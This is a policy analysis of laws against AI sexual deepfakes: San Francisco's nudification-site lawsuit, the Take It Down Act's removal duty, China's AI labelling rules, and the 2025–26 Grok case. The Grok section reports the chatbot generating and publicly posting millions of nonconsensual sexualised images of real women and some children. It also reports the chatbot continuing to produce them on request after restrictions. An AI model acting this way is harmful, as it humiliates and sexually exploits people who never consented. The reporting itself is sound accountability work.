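The number of fakes is a problem for any approach that goes after one offender at a time. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the British charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Koltai said the volume Strahler produced wasn't unusual for this kind of offender, and that a convincing fake now takes one photo and a dollar or less. Sending Strahler to prison stopped him, but it placed no duty on the companies behind the dozens of AI platforms on his phone.

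## August 2024 to 2026: removal within 48 hours and cases against nudification sites

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites in what city officials called the first suit of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

Victims could rarely have brought these cases themselves, because it is almost impossible to work out which website made a particular image, as Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. A prosecutor only needs to show that a site makes nude images of people without their consent, and these sites advertised that they did.

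### Older laws against new websites

Chiu relied on the Unfair Competition Law, under which he sought $2,500 per violation. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) accuses every defendant of breaking four other laws: AB 602 on sexual deepfakes, two other California rules on intimate images, and the 2022 federal law on such images, which may not cover fakes. The complaint adds 13 provisions on obscenity and child pornography against the operators of sites that allegedly also made nude images of children.

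Most of these laws punish people who disclose or distribute an image, whereas a nudification site returns the image to the customer who ordered it. The city argued that returning the image is itself distribution, and that the sites at least aid and abet customers who share the results. As a fallback, the city argued that the whole business is "unfair" because its harm greatly outweighs any benefit, a claim that doesn't depend on anyone having published anything.

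The city had much stronger evidence of knowledge. One site told customers not to waste time taking a woman out on dates when they could generate her nudes. Several claimed to require the consent of the person in the photo but, according to the complaint, accepted any picture without any checks.

By March 2025 the city had linked 22 sites to named operators. The table combines the complaint's allegations with Chiu's February 2026 update.

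| Alleged operator | Based in | Sites | Children allegedly undressed | Sites that seemed offline in March 2025 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ecom | Florida company with a Los Angeles address | 7 | No | 7 | – |
| Briver | New Mexico | 2 | Yes | 1 | Settled |
| Itai Tech | United Kingdom | 5 | No | None reported | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex | Estonia | 1 | No | None reported | Default judgment expected |
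| CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | 1 | No | 1 | Default judgment expected |
| Augustin Gribinets | Estonia | 1 | Yes | 1 | – |
| Artem and Bakhadyr Ashirbekov | Spain | 2 | Yes | 2 | – |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | Yes | 1 | Settled |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | Yes | 2 | City still trying to serve him |

### What closed

On these figures, 15 of the 22 sites had gone offline within seven months of the first filing. Chiu's totals are lower, at 10 in June 2025 and 11 in February 2026, apparently because he counts only the sites he first targeted. Both totals include sites that may have blocked visitors from California without shutting down.

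Briver settled first, agreeing to pay $100,000 in a deal a judge approved on 30 May 2025. At $2,500 per violation, that equals the penalty for 40 violations, which seems very little given that the defendants' sites together drew hundreds of millions of visits in a year. The permanent injunction probably matters more. It bars Briver and its owners from running any website that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography, so they can't just move to a new domain.

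Most of the other operators were abroad. In Fortune (2024), Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, predicted an "uphill battle". She said that if foreign operators ignored the suit, the city could still win by default and get orders against the companies that kept the sites running, such as domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors. The complaint asks for such an order and includes companies that provide sign-in services, since many of the sites let customers log in with a Google or Discord account.

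Some registrars and registries helped take sites down during the investigation without waiting for an order, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). It is unclear whether the court has since entered the default judgments Chiu expected. Payment processors may have less influence over some of these operators, because the city believed Tang and Xu took cryptocurrency.

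Particle News' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reported that Tang at first refused to shut down, claiming Section 230 protection and arguing that his tool was protected speech. Legal experts expected the suit to provoke wider First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Tang settled before any reported ruling on either defence. His Section 230 argument looks weak because the site's own system makes the picture. The free speech argument is harder to dismiss, though an order against a site that openly sells nudes of anyone is much easier to defend than a restriction on general image software.

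A closed site can also reopen under another name. In May 2024, before the suit, the Ashirbekovs allegedly moved the "undress" feature of one site to a new domain and told customers that functions and prices would stay the same. According to the complaint, operators whose sites had gone offline would probably restart them or open similar ones unless a court stopped them.

### Clothoff and the Italian regulator

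Clothoff, one of the best-known nudification services, shows that inaccessible websites don't necessarily mean a service has shut down. The San Francisco complaint alleged that Sol Ecom, the Florida company, owned Clothoff's main website, and said in March 2025 that all of Sol Ecom's sites appeared to be inaccessible. In August 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation into Clothoff.

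*The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) reports that on 1 October the Garante issued an urgent order against a different company, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd. of the British Virgin Islands. The order immediately restricted the company's handling of Italian users' data. Perhaps the service had changed owners, or one of the two authorities had named the wrong company. Either way, a European regulator was still acting against Clothoff months after it seemed to have disappeared from California.

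Data protection law is well suited to regulating nudification sites. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis to turn it into a nude image. The regulator doesn't have to show that anyone published the image or meant to hurt her. It found that Clothoff had no age restrictions, no system for checking consent and no notice that the images were AI-generated, according to datenschutz notizen. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* lists the provisions involved, which require companies to handle data lawfully and transparently, to be able to prove that they do, and to build data protection into their systems from the start.

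The order is narrower than its reasoning because it covers only Italian users, so it apparently does little about a customer elsewhere who uploads an Italian woman's photograph. In its summary of the year, Garante Privacy (2026) still described the restriction as provisional. A company in the British Virgin Islands can also ignore an Italian regulator more easily than Briver can ignore a judge in San Francisco.

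### Pressure on Apple and Google

In July 2026 Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight nudification apps from its App Store and that Google remove five from Google Play, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). He relied on AB 621, a 2025 California law he had sponsored, which also covers businesses that knowingly facilitate sexual deepfakes or recklessly help others to make them.

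The letters mentioned possible civil penalties and asked both companies to contact the city within 28 days. They also said both companies had received warnings for almost a year about their role in processing payments for such apps. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that Apple removed three of the apps in response and began closing their developers' accounts.

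In October Apple explicitly banned nudification apps, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, dismisses this as close to empty talk because Apple's rules already prohibited the apps. Sherman, who runs campaigns at the women's rights group UltraViolet, cites a Wired investigation from early November that found more than 400 apps capable of making sexual deepfakes. Wired presumably did much of its research before the new wording appeared, so the figure shows that many apps got through review under the old rule but doesn't prove that the change failed.

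She also cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from nudification apps. The estimate includes Grok, a general chatbot, so much of the money may have come from people who used the apps for something else.

### What the removal duty requires

Section 3 of the Take It Down Act, in force since 19 May 2026, uses the 48-hour rule to try to get the images off the internet. Unlike Chiu's suit, it does not target the tools used to make them.

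The Act covers services that mainly host users' posts. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else can still have a product that the Act covers. The Act also covers any public service that regularly publishes, curates, hosts or makes available intimate images of people who did not consent, including a site devoted to such images even if users contribute nothing.

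Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, notes that a parent may request removal for a child. It also advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, which is sensible because a victim may never have used the site where her picture appears.

Orrick says it is unclear what counts as a "reasonable" effort to find identical copies. The usual method is hashing, in which software computes a short code from each file and looks for matches. An ordinary hash changes if somebody crops or recompresses the picture. Perceptual hashing can recognise altered copies, and Orrick suggests that platforms consider it, but an altered copy may not count as "identical". A victim may therefore have to file another request if someone crops the image slightly and reposts it.

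A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Breaking the rules carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each ignored request as one violation, 100 of them could cost a platform about $5.3 million, which would be a serious sum for a small forum but trivial for Meta.

### What the FTC has done

About a week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore a valid request or offer no way to make one. In its advice to businesses, the FTC (2026) told platforms to be ready to show that they comply, and suggested numbering each request so that victims can track it.

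On 20 May the FTC (2026) announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It did not name the companies (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether any of them closed, complied or continued as before. In its published template for the letters, the FTC (2026) accuses the recipient of failing to provide a process for requesting removal, but adds that this isn't a formal finding. It gives the company 48 hours to contact the agency about its plan to comply.

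These letters may be useful because civil penalties depend on what a company knew, and a company that has received a letter will struggle to plead ignorance.

Since then the FTC has mostly taught the public about the law. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims in September what to do if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline, and its *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) advertised a December event for librarians. Two news searches and one web search found no lawsuit, settlement or complaint count under Section 3 up to early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the FTC is reluctant to enforce the law, because the duty was less than seven months old and the agency can investigate for much longer than that before it sues.

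Supporters are more impressed. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group that briefed the FTC shortly before the deadline, says emphatically in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that the Act is being enforced. But its two strongest examples, the seizure of CFAKE.com and James Strahler's conviction, fall under the Act's criminal provisions. For the removal duty, it cites only the letters and the complaint site.

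Some companies have changed their conduct anyway. Playboy, for example, has a request page titled *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, where it asks for everything a valid request must contain. Playboy was not among the 15 companies that got a reminder.

### A removal duty for tools that post nothing

A removal duty depends on the victim being able to find the image. But a nudification tool usually gives the image privately to one customer, who decides whether anyone else sees it.

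It is doubtful that such a tool is a covered platform. It isn't mainly a forum for users' posts. The FTC could argue that it regularly "makes available" nonconsensual intimate images because it delivers them to paying customers. But in the Act those words follow "publish, curate, host", which suggests a wider audience than the customer who ordered the images. The warning letters quote both definitions without indicating which applies. A tool that also displays its customers' results in a public gallery would much more clearly be covered.

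Even if the FTC won this argument, the victim would gain little. She probably won't know that the picture exists until the customer shares it, and then she can't tell which tool made it. If she did find out, the company could delete its copy within 48 hours, but the customer would still have his. The company could also fix the failure described in the letter by adding a request form, and continue making nude images of other people.

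The FTC has a better option in its general power over unfair business practices, which its letters also cite and which allows it to ask a court for an injunction. The letters mention a 2018 case in which the FTC accused a company called Emp Media of breaking the law against unfair practices by disclosing people's intimate images without consent. San Francisco used a similar approach against Briver. A nudification company could object that it discloses nothing to the public, but the FTC could reply, as Chiu did, that the business itself is unfair.

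The removal duty makes far more sense once the customer posts the picture on a social network, because the victim can then identify it and the network can take it down.

### False requests, over-removal and selective enforcement

The main argument against the removal duty is that it makes deletion the safe choice for platforms. A platform risks $53,088 if it wrongly keeps an image up, but nothing if it wrongly takes one down in good faith. It has two days to decide, and often cannot tell whether the person who signed the request is the person in the picture, or whether she consented.

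That makes false requests tempting, and someone could target a rival's lawful pornography, a news photograph that includes nudity, or an artist's work. Unlike the similar takedown system in American copyright law, the Take It Down Act's removal rules neither let the person who posted the material contest its removal nor make people liable for knowingly false claims. Orrick recommends that platforms tell both sides what they decided, which would at least alert the poster, but this is only advice.

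The FTC says the Act covers messaging apps, but a service with end-to-end encryption can't see what its users send. It is unclear how such a service would find an image, let alone identical copies of it.

On the first point, supporters reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture is less harmful than leaving up a sexual fake, because a platform can restore the picture, while a fake left up for a week may spread beyond anyone's control. The law also covers a fairly narrow category of images. A politician can't validly request the removal of a satirical video in which everybody is clothed, and a platform can see that at a glance. This reply is convincing for social networks, where few people lose much if a nude is removed by mistake. It is weaker for adult performers, who earn their living from images that look exactly like the ones the law targets and lose income when a platform wrongly removes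 them.

The concern about selective enforcement is harder to answer. Victims can't sue under the Act, so the FTC alone decides which platforms to pursue, and an administration could spare its friends and target companies that host its critics. The reminders went to a broad range of companies, which is mildly reassuring, but reminders carry no penalty, so the first few lawsuits will be a better test of whether enforcement is fair. The FTC could make favouritism easier to spot by publishing the names of companies it has warned and the number of complaints it has received about each.

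Figures on requests, refusals and response times would help settle the argument about over-removal. A very low refusal rate, for instance, might mean platforms were deleting whatever anyone asked them to. Orrick advises platforms to record every request and what they did about it, so those that follow its advice will have the figures.

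## September 2025 to 2026: China requires labels on all AI output

China's labelling duty begins when a model produces a file, earlier than the US removal duty, which begins when a victim finds the picture. On 14 March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies published the Labelling Measures, also translated as *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and keep the two tiers of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, with implicit labels on all output and explicit labels on output that might mislead people.

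The technical details are in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day. China's market regulator and standards administration published it as *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). It specifies what a "prominent" label looks like, which companies previously had to guess.

### From the model to the viewer

Suppose someone uses a Chinese app to generate a realistic vertical video of a flooded street. The app's developer must put words such as "AI-generated" at an edge or corner of the opening frame. The text must stay on screen for at least two seconds, and its height must be at least 5% of the frame's shortest side, or 54 pixels in a video 1,080 pixels wide. If the app allows downloads, the downloaded file must also contain the label.

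Two seconds isn't long, and someone who trims the opening of the video may remove the explicit label completely.

The 5% rule also applies to still pictures. Text can have a short statement at the beginning, middle or end, or a small "AI" mark. For audio, the developer can choose between a spoken notice and a rhythm of short–long, short–short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, defended the rhythm as concise and distinctive in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. But listeners who have never heard of the rule won't know that the beeps mean the audio is AI-generated.

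The developer must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture and sound. A field named "AIGC" records whether the content is AI-made, which company generated it, which platform last distributed it, and each company's reference number for the file. Chinese services must already verify their users' identities, so an investigator could in principle use the developer's number to trace the flood video to the man who made it.

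Invisible watermarks, which are part of the picture itself, are optional. Yu acknowledged that they are more robust, but said they would be too complex for many small and medium-sized sites. The CAC also limited the record to the last platform, to save companies the cost of storing the whole chain. These choices kept compliance costs low, but they also made the metadata label easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata.

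The app store should have checked the app's labelling documents before listing it. When the man posts the video, he must declare that it is AI-made, using a tool the platform has to provide. The platform checks the file as well, and the Chinese central government's measures sort what it finds into three groups:

| Group | What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
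| Confirmed | An implicit label identifying the content as AI-made | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| Declared | No implicit label, but the user says it is AI-made | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

Oddly, even when a user plainly admits that content is AI-generated, the platform labels it only as something that "may" be. In all three cases the platform adds its own details to the metadata, so a video uploaded without an implicit label should then have one.

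The duty to look for suspected content is weaker than the table suggests. Yu wrote that detection isn't mandatory, although *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes platforms as having to detect AI material actively. The text of the measures supports Yu, because the duty to add a notice applies once a platform has detected something. A platform with a poor detector could miss a lot of AI content without clearly breaking the rule.

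### Paying to lose the visible label

The man can also ask the developer for a version with no explicit label. Article 9 allows this if the user agreement makes clear that labelling is now his responsibility, and the developer must keep logs for at least six months. The implicit label must stay in the file. This option makes sense for, say, an artist who is happy to disclose that she used AI but doesn't want a notice printed across her picture.

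The measures don't mention money, and ByteDance, the company behind the video platform Douyin, handles requests for unmarked output differently across its products. According to Qian, ByteDance's short-drama service, Dramart, explains the legal rules to users who choose unmarked output. Its image and video generator, Jimeng, marks output for free users but not for paying subscribers.

Jimeng's arrangement seems to comply with the text of Article 9 if the agreement and logs meet its requirements. But fraudsters can pay a subscription fee just as artists can, and charging the fee gives the company a commercial reason to make the label annoying.

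### From app removals to ByteDance

On 25 November 2025, the CAC announced action against apps with poor labelling. It had summoned the operators of "a batch of" mobile apps, set deadlines for corrections, and had apps removed from stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *China* also lists warnings among the sanctions. Neither summary names any of the apps or gives their number.

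On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 user accounts on platforms including Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat, and the removal of more than 543,000 items. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became compulsory.

TechNode (2026) reported that the violations included invented stories, fake incidents and impersonation of public figures. The title of the CAC's notice, which the law firm Merits & Tree lists in its *人工智能月刊* (2026), refers to false information spread without AI labels. The counts therefore give little idea of how regulators treat harmless unlabeled content.

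The CAC ordered platforms to step up their inspections, but the reports mention no penalty for any platform. Rednote, the social network also known as Xiaohongshu, responded within a day. It said it would label undeclared AI posts itself and restrict their distribution, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026).

On 28 April the CAC said that three services from the developer ByteDance had failed to label AI content effectively: Jimeng, the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad) and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with AI characters. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported that inspectors had found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the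 staff responsible.

Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of the penalties. The press reports also omit which labels were missing, who the staff were and how long the company had to make corrections. It is unclear whether Jimeng's paid option was part of the complaint. Qian's article, written about two months later, still describes that option, which suggests it wasn't.

Even so, this is the best evidence that developers' duty to label is enforceable. The company and products are known, and the complaint was about the labels themselves, with no allegation that anyone had used the output to deceive people. A warning is a light penalty for a company of ByteDance's size. Penalties for individual employees may have more effect on how the company labels output from its next product, though that depends on what the penalties were.

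### The campaigns of 2026

Two days later the CAC launched a four-month campaign against AI misuse. Its targets included disinformation, harm to minors and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values, according to CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

Poor labelling was a named target only in the first phase, along with unregistered models, weak safety filters and the deliberate corruption of training data. The CAC's July notice, carried by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) as *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), also reports that Huawei's app store had added a special check of generative AI apps' filings and labels. The second phase concentrated on harmful content and impersonation. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September the app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their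 vetting, partly by rechecking apps they already listed.

The table gives the totals the CAC announced, including those from a 2025 campaign that predates the measures. All the figures except 13,421 and 3,961 are rounded.

| Announced or reported | Target | Accounts penalised | Items removed | AI products, sites or apps dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | Abuse of AI, including missing labels | 3,700 | 960,000 | 3,500 |
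| 12 February 2026 | False posts without AI labels | 13,421 | 543,000 | – |
| 3 May 2026 | "Self-media" accounts, run by individuals or small outlets | 98,000 | – | – |
| 12 May 2026 | Short videos, since January | 68,000 | 520,000 | – |
| 6 July 2026 | AI campaign, first phase | 26,000 | 6 million | 14,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | AI campaign, second phase | 49,000 | 5.6 million | 2,400 |
| 6 November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures | 3,961 | 47,000 | – |

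The sum of these figures would not be the number of penalties for missing labels. The self-media accounts had also failed to give sources for news or to disclose that scenes were fictional, according to MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026). The short-video figures come from a wider effort against misleading and hard-to-verify clips, in which regulators told 12 large platforms to test and improve their labelling tools, Yicai Global (2026) reported. Some accounts may also appear in more than one row.

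The CAC discloses much more about users than about companies. In its notice of 6 November, it printed partly masked account names and explained what the users had done. Some had sold goods with synthetic versions of celebrities' voices, and two accounts had spread rumours, such as a false claim that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. But the CAC said only that it had dealt with "platforms with prominent problems" according to law, without naming them or specifying the sanctions.

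The CAC notices and press reports on these actions mention no fine for a missing label. The sanctions they disclose against companies are summonses, correction orders, warnings, removal from app stores and closure.

In September the broadcasting regulator also said that AI-made programmes must carry labels and that people must review the finished work (李, 2026, *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识*). It announced no penalties at the time. On 24 November the police published ten cases of people using AI to make up and spread rumours, according to *公安部网安局公布10起使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (梁 and 郝, 2026). Like the Gansu train crash case, these cases concerned the falsehood more than the lack of a label.

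### How well companies and users complied

Large companies started labelling. According to Yu's preliminary figures, developers such as Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen and Wenxin labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, most of them presumably chatbot replies that nobody posted. Platforms including Douyin, Bilibili, Rednote and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million items, or nearly two million a day.

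In an official survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly seen more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. But none of these figures measures how many posts should have had a label and didn't.

A researcher from ChinaTalk, a publication about China, found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote in February 2026, after the CAC had begun pressing platforms to act. In early June, during the next campaign, Qian still found many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. These observations didn't come from a random sample, so they show that unlabelled videos were easy to find but not what share of AI videos lacked labels.

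Platforms also put AI notices on human work. Rednote and Weibo users complained about flags on text they had written themselves in a popular format, and digital artists found their drawings marked "may contain AI". Some artists began livestreaming their drawing to prove the work was theirs. When a platform finds no metadata or declaration, it can judge a post by little except how it looks or reads, and detectors are unreliable, especially on photographs only partly edited with AI.

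Article 10 forbids labelling that harms other people's lawful interests, so a wrongly flagged artist can invoke it. But the enforcement actions described above concern missing labels and harmful content. Repeated wrong flags may also encourage honest artists to learn how to avoid detection.

Learning to remove labels isn't difficult. Qian found paid services for removing visible labels on the shopping site Taobao and free tools on GitHub, the software-sharing site. Some AI companies offer watermark removers that work on the labels their own generators add. Article 10 bans supplying tools for maliciously removing labels, and Yu promised firm action against suppliers. The CAC's July notice mentions 1,300 illegal AI products taken off sale, which may include some of these tools, but it gives no breakdown.

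How strictly a platform enforces the rules also depends on its business. From January to April 2026, Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI, about 60 times the number of accounts in the CAC's February announcement. Rednote has its own reason to act, since people use it to hear from other people. A platform that earns its money from traffic may be more willing to leave synthetic videos alone.

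### 960,000 removals and 130 million uploads

Qian illustrates the scale of the problem by comparing the 960,000 items that regulators cleared in two months with the more than 130 million videos people upload to the Chinese internet every day. Over 60 days, that comes to about 7.8 billion videos, or roughly 8,000 uploads for every item removed.

The comparison shows how little a campaign can do by removing posts directly. Neither number measures any part of the compliance rate, which is the share of AI-made posts requiring a label that have one.

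Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported the campaign behind these removals in June 2025, more than two months before the Labelling Measures took effect. The removals covered illegal and harmful content generally, so they could include correctly labelled fakes. The 130 million uploads include everyday videos of all kinds.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of uploads, or 1.3 million videos a day, were AI-made and needed labels. Over 60 days, 7.8 million unlabelled videos would appear if 90% had labels, and 39 million if only half did. Regulators could remove 960,000 items in either case, so we can't tell from the number of removals which labelling rate is closer to the truth.

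The jump from 960,000 items in 2025 to 6 million in the first phase of the 2026 campaign doesn't mean compliance got worse. Regulators may have looked harder or included more kinds of content, or people may have posted more AI material. A better test would be to upload a few thousand AI-made videos, some with their metadata intact and some without, and count how many the platforms label. Researchers would also need to upload human-made videos to see how many are wrongly labeled as AI-made.

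### Testable rules and tolerable violations

Yu argues that the system turned old questions about what is AI-made, who made it and where it came from into rules that companies can follow and officials can check. The argument is convincing as it applies to developers, because an inspector can generate a picture with Jimeng, measure the label and read the metadata without having to decide what "prominent" means. The ByteDance case may well have started this way, since the CAC said inspections had revealed the problems.

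Yu's argument is much weaker for platforms. The standard sets the height of a label but not the share of AI posts that a platform must catch, and Qian describes the official guidance on detection as non-binding and vague. An inspector who finds an unlabelled AI video on Weibo can't tell from the standard whether Weibo broke a rule or just missed one video. Yu also claims that the system has narrowed the space for false information, but his figures are label counts and survey results, which can't establish that.

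Qian's idea of a tolerable range of violations offers another explanation, that regulators repeat campaigns to remind everyone they are watching. The evidence fits this account better than it fits a CAC official's claim, made after the ByteDance action and reported by TechNode, that there was no room for compromise. Unlabelled videos stayed easy to find after successive campaigns, and shops openly sold tools for removing labels.

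Still, the evidence is also consistent with the CAC wanting to end violations and being unable to. It has published no threshold for what it will tolerate. Yu described the next step as moving from "basic implementation" to "comprehensive and standardized implementation", so officials may regard the current level of violations as temporary. Either way, the absence of a label gives viewers little reason to believe a video is real.

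More domestic campaigns also wouldn't deal with content made on overseas services. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, a video service for overseas users, doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules and adds no visible watermark by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN, which hides their location, and post the videos on Chinese platforms. Those platforms may then have to rely only on users' honesty and their own detectors to identify the videos as AI-generated.

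## January to December 2026: the Grok cases and liability for a system's outputs

Labeling a picture as AI-generated does little for the woman in it. At the end of December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, discovered that they could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so it both produced the pictures and published them. xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company, but most of the lawsuits began under the old name.

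### How Grok came to undress people

xAI had launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in the summer of 2025, according to Euronews (2026). In December it gave all X users tools to generate and edit pictures, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports from a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Someone who saw a woman's photo on X could tag Grok and ask for the same photo with her in a bikini, or in less. She didn't have to use Grok, or even know about the request.

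Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Some of the women pictured were actresses or influencers, and others were ordinary users. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, said in a video quoted by DW, "I was involuntarily undressed by Elon Musk's Grok on X."

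Many users simply asked Grok to remove a person's clothes. According to Virginia's lawsuit, xAI's published instructions for Grok included "assume good intent" and a note that words like "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a child. A model with those instructions will tend to interpret ambiguous requests in the user's favor.

### Counting the images

Besides the Times, two campaigning research groups published estimates. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published first, in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, followed later in January, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures.

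| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | Analysis of images collected from Grok's account | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or fluid meant to look sexual |
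| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | – | 1.8 million | 3 million |
| Children | 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger | – | 101 sexualised images in the sample, or about 23,000 in total |

The estimates are closer than they first appear. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire looked like women, or about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's 41%. CCDH's share is higher partly because it also counted men and children. CCDH is hardly neutral about X, since Musk sued it over its research in 2023; a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. But the Times's separate count supports the rough scale of CCDH's estimate.

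These figures don't count how many people were undressed against their will. CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users will have asked for pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist.

The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, each representing about 231 others. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age by appearance adds errors in both directions. The 2% from AI Forensics isn't comparable, since it includes 18-year-olds and pictures that weren't sexual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That claims more than the evidence supports, because CCDH's category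 included children in swimwear, and whether such a picture is illegal depends on the picture and the country. Even if the estimate were several times too high, Grok would still have posted thousands of sexualised pictures of children in 11 days.

The prevalence of swimwear also helps explain which laws the authorities used. The criminal offense in the Take It Down Act covers "intimate" images, a term that *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says is typically interpreted to mean nudes. The offense will often not cover a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini, however humiliating she finds the picture.

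### What xAI changed, and where

On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users (Holyrood gives the date as 9 January). On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

These changes worked on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of the improvement therefore came before or just as X announced the second restriction. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". That is a little unfair, since the Times found that the number of images fell significantly, and paying users are usually easier to identify.

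But the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualised images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them when the reporters asked, even after they said the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated. By this point Grok worked much like the nudification sites San Francisco had sued, because each picture went privately to one customer.

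Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly available in posts on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that images remained accessible at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. The American duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours didn't begin until May.

### The Commission's investigation

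The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Its notice, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), sets out two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including the spread of illegal images and harm to women. The other is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions with a critical impact on those risks.

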